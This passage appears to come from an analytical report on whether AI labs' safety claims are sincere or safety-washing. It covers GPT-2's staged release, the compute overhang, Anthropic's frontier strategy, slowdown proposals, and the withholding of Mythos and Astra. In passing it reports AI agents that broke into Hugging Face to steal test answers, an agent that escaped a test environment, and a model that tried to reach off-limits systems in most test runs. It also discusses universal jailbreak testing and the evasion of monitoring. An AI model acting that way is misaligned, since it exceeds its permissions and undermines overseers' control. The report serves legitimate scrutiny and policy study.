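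Six years later, OpenAI came close to agreeing with the critics who had called its fears overblown. Its March 2025 post "How we think about safety and alignment" described progress towards AGI as continuous and stressed the value of iterative deployment. OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to the older belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. If AGI did arrive that way, it wrote, developers would learn about safety by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

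Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about how to release GPT-2. He praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting this part of its history. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had widened access in steps and shared lessons at each one. He also said that none of the caution had depended on thinking AGI would come suddenly, and that many security experts had thanked the company for being cautious.

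The release schedule supports Brundage's account. He was well placed to know what people were thinking at the time, though he is also defending his own work, and OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake. Nobody could be sure in February 2019 that the harm would be small, and releasing the smaller versions first was a reasonable way to find out.

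Brundage was more worried about what the new account would justify. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and should otherwise "just keep shipping". He and OpenAI both favour iterative deployment, but they seem to disagree about what a company should do while it is uncertain. With GPT-2, OpenAI limited access at first and widened it as it learned more. Under the approach Brundage feared, a company would release a model widely and restrict access only after strong evidence of danger. A company could describe either policy as iterative deployment, which makes the term easy to use for safety-washing.

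Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a more basic objection. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. The objection has become stronger since. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If so, each release is a larger step, and the lessons of the last one go out of date sooner. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, argued that gradual rollouts can also expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

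OpenAI would probably release models often even if it didn't believe in iterative deployment, because it earns money from them and has rivals to keep up with. Release frequency is therefore weak evidence of what it believes, and its conduct between releases is better evidence. A company that released models in order to learn would start with a small group of users, take time to study what they did, publish the results and delay the next model if they were bad. GPT-2's release had several of these features. Nolan notes that the 2025 post did not mention staged deployment.

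### Chips that pile up

A compute overhang is computing power that exists but that AI developers have not yet used. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for one training run quadruples every year. A lab that trains a new model annually would use four times as much each time. If every lab stopped training for three years while chip production continued, the first run afterwards could use 64 times as much computing power as the last run before the pause. Society would then face a far more capable model without having had any experience with the ones in between.

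Altman made this argument in "Planning for AGI and beyond", an essay he wrote for OpenAI in February 2023. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest if AGI came early and progress from the first AGI to much more powerful systems was slow. An earlier start would leave less of an overhang, and slower progress would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

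Later that year, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave a related reason against trying to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. The cost of building one falls every year and more groups are trying, so they thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. This is a reason to doubt that a ban could work, but it doesn't show that building faster is safer.

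The overhang argument is most convincing if chips keep improving whatever AI companies do. Manufacturers have other customers, and a pause by one lab would hardly affect them. But AI companies are now a major reason chip factories expand. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. If all the labs slowed down and ordered less, manufacturers would presumably make fewer chips, and the overhang would be smaller than the argument predicts. A lab that races ahead adds to demand and helps pay for the chips that will make the next models more powerful.

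Altman's plans make the argument harder to take at face value. In February 2024, a year after the essay, The Wall Street Journal described his idea for a chip venture worth five to seven trillion dollars in investment. Altman joked on Twitter, "fk it why not 8". According to the New Yorker article, as quoted by thezvi, many OpenAI employees learned of the plan from this coverage. Leike recalled that the general reaction was "Wait, what?"

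The plan might not create an overhang if labs put new chips to work as soon as the factories deliver them, since an overhang consists of unused chips. But Altman wanted to avoid an overhang so that progress would be slow enough for people to learn and adapt, and trillions of dollars' worth of extra chips would make progress faster. Someone could still favour the plan for the good reason that it would make AI cheaper or more widely available, but that doesn't show that building quickly is safer.

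Altman also told staff at an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in" on the plan. Leike sent him a message urging him not to give the false impression that they had approved it. Altman's statement could still be true, because a company can inform a team without asking for its approval. But staff who heard it would reasonably have assumed that someone had weighed the risks and found them acceptable. If Leike's account is right, Altman used the existence of the safety teams to reassure people about a decision those teams had not made, which is safety-washing even if his statement was true. The account would be stronger if the message were public.

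Altman had the same commercial reasons to want more chips whether or not he believed the overhang argument. If the argument had guided him, he would have had to treat a sudden increase in the chip supply as a safety problem. He might have tied the expansion to progress in alignment research or asked Leike's team to assess the plan before it reached the newspapers. Nothing in the reported plan suggests that he did either.

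### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic is the company most closely associated with the argument that careful developers must stay at the frontier. Its main premise is that someone will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, quotes Anthropic describing its work as "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. In "Core Views on AI Safety", from March 2023, the company also argued that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them.

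OpenAI's safety plans also depend on building more capable AI. The first goal in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) includes building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment, much as the superalignment team had intended. A system that can do alignment research can probably speed up other AI research too, so this plan could cause the rapid self-improvement that makes safety urgent.

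Anthropic expects to influence its competitors as well as its own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

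This is Amodei's own account, but it has some outside support. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that when Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, Altman wrote within hours that "we will do the same". *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

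But a leading company also pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei says the Race to the Top works better from the front but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore induces others to run both races, towards better safety practices and towards superintelligence. He believes even Anthropic's own practices are woefully inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. Spreading the industry's best practices could be worth some acceleration if they are nearly good enough, but otherwise the acceleration may be the larger effect.

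If Anthropic still cared about safety but stopped believing that being at the frontier made AI safer, it could stay slightly behind, where it would still have strong models to study and would put less pressure on its rivals. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent for companies that aren't leading. If Anthropic cared only about profit, it would try to lead, as it does now. Its position at the frontier is therefore poor evidence of whether safety or profit motivates it, and any lead it gives up for safety is better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead many times. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

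A careful company could also build up a lead and then use it for safety work. According to CA23, Anthropic's behaviour amounts to racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 estimates that this lead will be less than a month. Amodei believes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave even an extra year or two. If both estimates are roughly right, winning the race won't give Anthropic enough time, and it has to persuade others to slow down with it.

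### Slowing down if everyone else does

By mid-2026, an essay from the Anthropic Institute had openly raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026) discusses the essay in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and describes how antitrust law might forbid such a pause. The legal concern has some basis. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter labs from testing models together or sharing safety information. Anthropic also argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company at second hand as saying that it "would change who the front-runner is".

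In July, staff at several labs petitioned for a slowdown. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to steal the answers to their cybersecurity test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted government-backed rules because no company could credibly slow down alone. Early in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that labs could not safely keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer". Mink points out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that OpenAI had launched a new model, Astra, only days before, with confident claims about its alignment.

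Amodei's essay followed on September 12, days after Coxon resigned. He proposed three steps to slow AI progress without halting it. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to check whether it keeps its commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third is to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two depend on other companies and governments.

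Amodei also explained that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The explanation is plausible, and it also suits Anthropic. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is now winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

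Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, implies in the title that Amodei planned for the proposal to fail. But an offer to slow down if others do can be sincere and still cost nothing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Companies A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. If they make the same choice, each earns 5 points of profit. If only one of them races, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. Racing also creates a danger that both companies care about. The danger takes 2 points from each of them if one company races, and 4 points from each if both do. After subtracting the danger from the profit, the results are:

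| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together, so A can sincerely say it wants a slowdown and will join one if B does. But A does better by racing, whatever B chooses. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B slows down, and 1 instead of −1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race, and A never has to keep its promise.

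Now suppose A cares only about profit. It earns 5 points whether both companies race or both slow down, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. It can still make the same public promise as a worried company, because it can be fairly sure that B will race.

Enforcement would help to distinguish worried companies from those interested only in profit. If a regulator fined companies 3 points for racing, a worried A would do better by slowing down no matter what B did, and so would a worried B. Each would end up with 5 points instead of 1, so worried companies should want such a regulator, while a company interested only in profit would gain nothing from it. The test is less clear for a real market leader, which might support a slowdown to preserve its lead and profits. Trent (2026) makes that accusation in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that the word "frontier" works "like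 a moat".

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. This is better evidence of concern than a conditional promise, though it isn't conclusive because Anthropic is in a strong position. The voluntary part of his proposals is weaker. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also notes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", a step he could have considered without waiting for OpenAI.

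Politics made it less likely that anyone would soon have to keep a conditional promise. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, but Grech says President Trump rejected the idea within two days as a gift to China. Amodei says a White House accord later supported steps similar to embedded evaluators, but evaluators alone don't slow anything down.

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to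 a lab that didn't. Because the proposal leaves these points open, a company can support it without changing any of its plans.

OpenAI has taken some steps against its own competitive interests. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, and it says it did so "at a real competitive cost". The pause was partly a response to an accident, but OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to do the same, so a lab can slow down alone at least for a while. OpenAI has also published its scores on perplexity, the measure it wants to use for the limits. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

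Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but described three problems with perplexity, the measure OpenAI had chosen. The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his example in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than its o3 model but scored lower on a broader measure of ability, 137 to 149, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

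The second problem Kaplan raises is that a lab could make its score look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries that labs would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. This would create an overhang of methods instead of chips, and progress could jump when the limit was lifted.

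A company that wanted to avoid a limit could raise objections like these indefinitely, but in this case they seem sound. Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, not at either company, and their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) also found the measure easy to game. They report that Pachocki himself had listed as a problem the measure's failure to capture the effects of later training. They still thought that a simple limit, under which labs would train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months, would be better than nothing. Kaplan wants to track other things as well, including a model's ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would make a better limit, but the labs would have to agree on more before any of them had to slow down.

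Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would reverse the order. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland's plan also depends on what rivals do, but the companies would have to slow down before they knew what that was. The slowdown would be wasted if China raced anyway. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

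## Withholding a model as caution and as publicity

A company that won't pause all development can still withhold a single finished model because it is dangerous. The company loses sales by doing so, which looks like a clear case of putting safety first. But since GPT-2, sceptics have suspected that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a good way to advertise it.

### How a warning could sell

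Every AI company claims that its newest model is powerful, so buyers have reason to discount the claim. A company that warns about its model seems to be admitting something against its own interest. People may believe the warning where they would ignore a boast, although both imply that the model is very capable. Holding the model back also makes access scarce, so firms that get it early feel chosen and the rest have a reason to ask for it. If the danger is to banks or power grids, governments have to take an interest, and the company gets meetings with officials who buy AI and write the rules for it.

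Hendrix made an early version of this argument in *The Saga at OpenAI* (2023), after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Nobody outside knew why the board had acted, and people speculated that a breakthrough had alarmed it. Hendrix called the speculation "a marketing boost for the company" because it made OpenAI's products seem "both powerful and fearsome". He was describing the effect of the rumours and did not accuse OpenAI of starting them.

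The argument works better for some dangers than for others. Warning that a chatbot gives bad medical advice would not help sell it. But a model that can break into software can also help the software's owners find vulnerabilities, so a warning about hacking also advertises a useful ability. When Anthropic launched two versions of one model in June 2026, it warned that people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. In the next paragraph, it described the less restricted version as having the strongest such abilities "of any model in the world".

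On the rival account, the danger is real and holding the model back is the right response. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can report it for repair or use it to break in. If defenders get a powerful flaw-finding model first, they can fix some flaws before attackers have the same tool. A general release would give both sides the model at the same time, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

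The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| | If the company is exaggerating | If the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Test results** | Outsiders find an ordinary improvement, or cannot test the model | Outsiders find a large improvement in the ability the company warned about |
| **Terms of access** | Valuable customers get the model first | People who can repair what the model could break get it first |
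| **Length of the restriction** | It lasts as long as the publicity is useful | It lasts until defenders or safeguards are ready |
| **What ends it** | A rival catches up, or the product is ready to sell | The company meets a safety condition that it set in advance |

A company can also withhold a dangerous model for good reasons and enjoy the attention. The table therefore tests only whether the company exaggerated, and a company that passes may still have wanted publicity.

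### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It gave a group of partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It also published a 244-page model card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as Anthropic's first for a model it was not making commercially available.

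Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary. InfoQ (2026) reported that others were reminded of GPT-2. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. The sceptic wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped, but didn't doubt all of the results.

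The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, published some of the answers the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

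Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to catch up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks. On the hardest exercises, it scored 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe, and sceptics asked why Anthropic could not do the same with Mythos.

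Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some of the comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the older tests, which hid the difference between them. When Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests, including newer and harder ones, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about 3. The margins of error are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

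Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already found. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a much better model, but Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

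In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos was much better at both finding and exploiting flaws. It was right about exploiting them but may have overstated the improvement in finding them. The thousands of flaws it cited were also evidence about finding, where the case for a large improvement is weaker. Still, an attack requires both skills, and a large improvement in one can make attacks easier. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, argues that Mythos shows a dangerous threshold effect. If so, the danger could rise sharply without an equally sharp rise in test scores. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question after making an explainer video that some people considered too alarmist.

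The number of real attacks doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos. By September, software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic may have exaggerated, or the restriction and the repairs may have worked. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, largely with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Those attacks support a general worry about AI and hacking more than Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

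### Who got in, and what ended the restriction

Glasswing's partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to the AI vendor WaveSpeed. These organisations run or maintain software that much of the world depends on, so it makes sense to involve them in repairing it. Many of them are also among the most valuable customers an AI company could have, and free credits are a common way to win customers. Only one of these six, the Linux Foundation, is a nonprofit, and it fits the safety explanation better than the sales one.

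Anthropic may also have restricted the model because it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone. InfoQ reported speculation that the model was extremely expensive. Anthropic later released a model of the same class at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and planned to remove the new model from subscription plans after two weeks until it had more capacity. A company that can't meet demand gives up less by holding a model back, so this possibility makes the restriction a weaker sign of commitment to safety, though nothing suggests that a shortage was Anthropic's main reason.

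The restriction on general access lasted nine weeks. In April, Anthropic had said it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but hoped to offer all its users models of that class once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen for risky requests. If a request concerns hacking, or most topics in biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is told about the switch. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happens in under 5% of sessions.

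Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to test these safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets round a model's protections on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours. This fits the safety account well, because Anthropic had named the condition in advance and then did substantial work to meet it. The company also accepted some inconvenience to users, telling Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first.

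Anthropic was also in a hurry, and wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Broad filters are a reasonable way to release a dangerous model early. But the software industry had only nine weeks to prepare, and Anthropic ended the wait based on the state of its filters rather than the state of the world's software. This matters little if the filters hold, since the public can't use the dangerous abilities, but attackers who get past them will find many flaws that nobody has yet repaired.

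The classifiers also look for "distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic's stated safety reason for blocking it is that developers in authoritarian countries could copy the model's abilities and release them without safeguards. That could well happen, but any company would also want to stop competitors copying its best product. Blocking distillation is therefore little evidence of how far Anthropic will go for safety, unlike the hacking filter, which turns away some paying customers to protect other people.

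### When the government restricts a model

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the U.S. government", according to Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This is the kind of access to officials that the marketing argument predicts. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both of its new models. Customers could not use them again until 1 July. If Anthropic's warnings helped persuade officials that the models were dangerous, the publicity cost the company revenue. Other companies now have a commercial reason to be careful about how loudly they warn.

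OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, its next major model, and Lawfare reports that it did so at the government's request. An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government early access to top models, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI could perhaps have refused, but it had just seen, or was about to see, what happened to Anthropic's models.

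The table's predictions don't apply to GPT-5.6 in the same way, because OpenAI did not choose the restriction alone. The restriction's length and terms may reflect what officials feared or wanted, so they are poor evidence of either caution or salesmanship at OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government or the company itself restricted a release. A company that described a government's restriction as its own precaution would be safety-washing, even if the precaution was a good one.

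### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) warned that the company could not rule out a Critical rating, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, for its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

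On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first time OpenAI had put any model at that level. The company had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Within days it launched GPT-6 Astra, reserving the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and, later, for approved defenders. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests it should have refused, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in twelve still got through, OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring.

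The launch came about four weeks after the first warning. Someone who suspected a publicity campaign could point out that OpenAI had announced a frightening new model, kept people waiting briefly and then sold it. The delay to internal work is harder to explain as publicity, since it slowed OpenAI down where customers could not see it. But in September outsiders had to take most of this on trust, including the rating.

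The AI Security Institute supplied an independent check in December with *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports on a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building. Unlike its earlier networks, this one followed many standard security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI launched in November, broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost and time as $168 and 15.4 hours. The five hours in the headline was its fastest run.

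The institute concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Three of the test's conditions affect how much it proves:

- **The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.** That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could get the released version to do.
- **Nobody was defending the network.** It had automatic security controls, but no staff to notice an intruder and respond, so the test can't show whether the models would escape detection at a real company.
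- **The models started with more access than the institute had intended.** This was a setup mistake. They had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold.

The extra access is the most serious problem for the rating, because OpenAI's second condition concerns carrying out an attack from start to finish, and the access helped the models with the first part. But GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the mistake didn't make the network easy. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately. The test also divided the models exactly where OpenAI had, between High and Critical. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this network required.

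*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports less dramatic results from another outside test, on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular classes as Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the Elite class above that. These results make the first of OpenAI's two conditions look less certain than the second, though a model has to meet only one of them.

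Together, the tests are enough to reject the idea that OpenAI invented the danger. The NCSC took it seriously and published its response as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). OpenAI had also let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, then published its rating for the model two weeks before the institute's results came out. If OpenAI had been exaggerating, it would have run a considerable risk that those results would contradict it.

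### Why the companies spoke

OpenAI had at least three possible reasons for its August notice. It may have thought the public ought to know, as it said. It may have wanted attention for an upcoming product. And it had a reputation to repair, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier, though OpenAI stated in both posts that Astra had not been involved in the break-in. All three reasons would have led to much the same announcement, and no test of a model, including the institute's, can show which mattered most. Emails or testimony about the decision could help to separate them.

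Failing that, readers can check whether a company also reports dangers that make its products look bad, such as a tendency to ignore instructions, and not only those that might impress customers, such as skill at hacking. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, had tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of the tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which were run without the usual safeguards. The figure was embarrassing, but OpenAI published it next to the new model's score of zero, which made it a good argument for upgrading. Anthropic had less to gain from one of its disclosures in June. While advertising how well Fable 5's safeguards had stood up to testing, it added that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing window.

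## Safety reviews under launch pressure

Testers who get only a short time with a model, as the AI Security Institute did with Fable 5, cannot report what they would have found in another month. The lab usually decides how much time they get, often before anyone knows what the tests will show. It can then truthfully say that it reviewed the model for safety, even if no finding would have changed the launch date.

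### How a review stops deciding anything

The simplest way for launch pressure to weaken a safety review is for a company to set the launch date first. Suppose a lab plans to finish training on 1 June, test for three weeks and launch on 1 July. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date does not change, the testers have nine days. Nobody chose to weaken the review, but it is now less than half as long. If the testers find something serious on the eighth day, there is no time to repair it, so managers must either postpone a public launch or promise to fix the problem later. Someone who wants a delay also has to show that the model is dangerous, when the launch team should have had to show that it was safe enough.

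Written safety policies don't necessarily prevent rushed testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing organisation METR, lists the timing and frequency of tests among the topics these policies cover. But a company can follow a rule to test before deployment and still give the testers too little time.

Reviewers can also lose their influence if they answer to people who want the launch. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company split the team's work among senior staff in existing teams and described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

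OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and in both accounts different people are responsible for different dangers. If OpenAI has described the reporting line correctly, these reviewers at least answer to someone whose job is safety. Constantin's worry that no single team considers all the dangers together is still reasonable, because a model that is somewhat worrying in several areas may be more dangerous than any one specialist can see.

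A company can also avoid a review by deciding that it doesn't apply. It might classify a release as a small trial, an upgrade to an approved model or an experiment. Sometimes this is a sensible way to save time, but it also lets whoever makes the decision release a model without overruling a reviewer. Two disputes about OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board concern whether people could bypass the board, which OpenAI set up with Microsoft to examine models before release.

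### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft at first disputed that the test had used an OpenAI model. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about it on 7 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission.

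Campbell was a witness for Musk, but parts of her testimony helped OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model in India did not present a huge risk. Her objection was that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

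These concessions make her more believable about the missed review, since she was plainly not saying whatever would help Musk most. They also weaken the episode as evidence that OpenAI exposed people to serious danger. It is still good evidence that the Safety Board could not stop a partner from going ahead without a review, even though the partner had helped set up the board. A low-risk model is also the easiest kind to delay, so if a company skips the review then, it is hard to be confident that it will wait when the model is more valuable.

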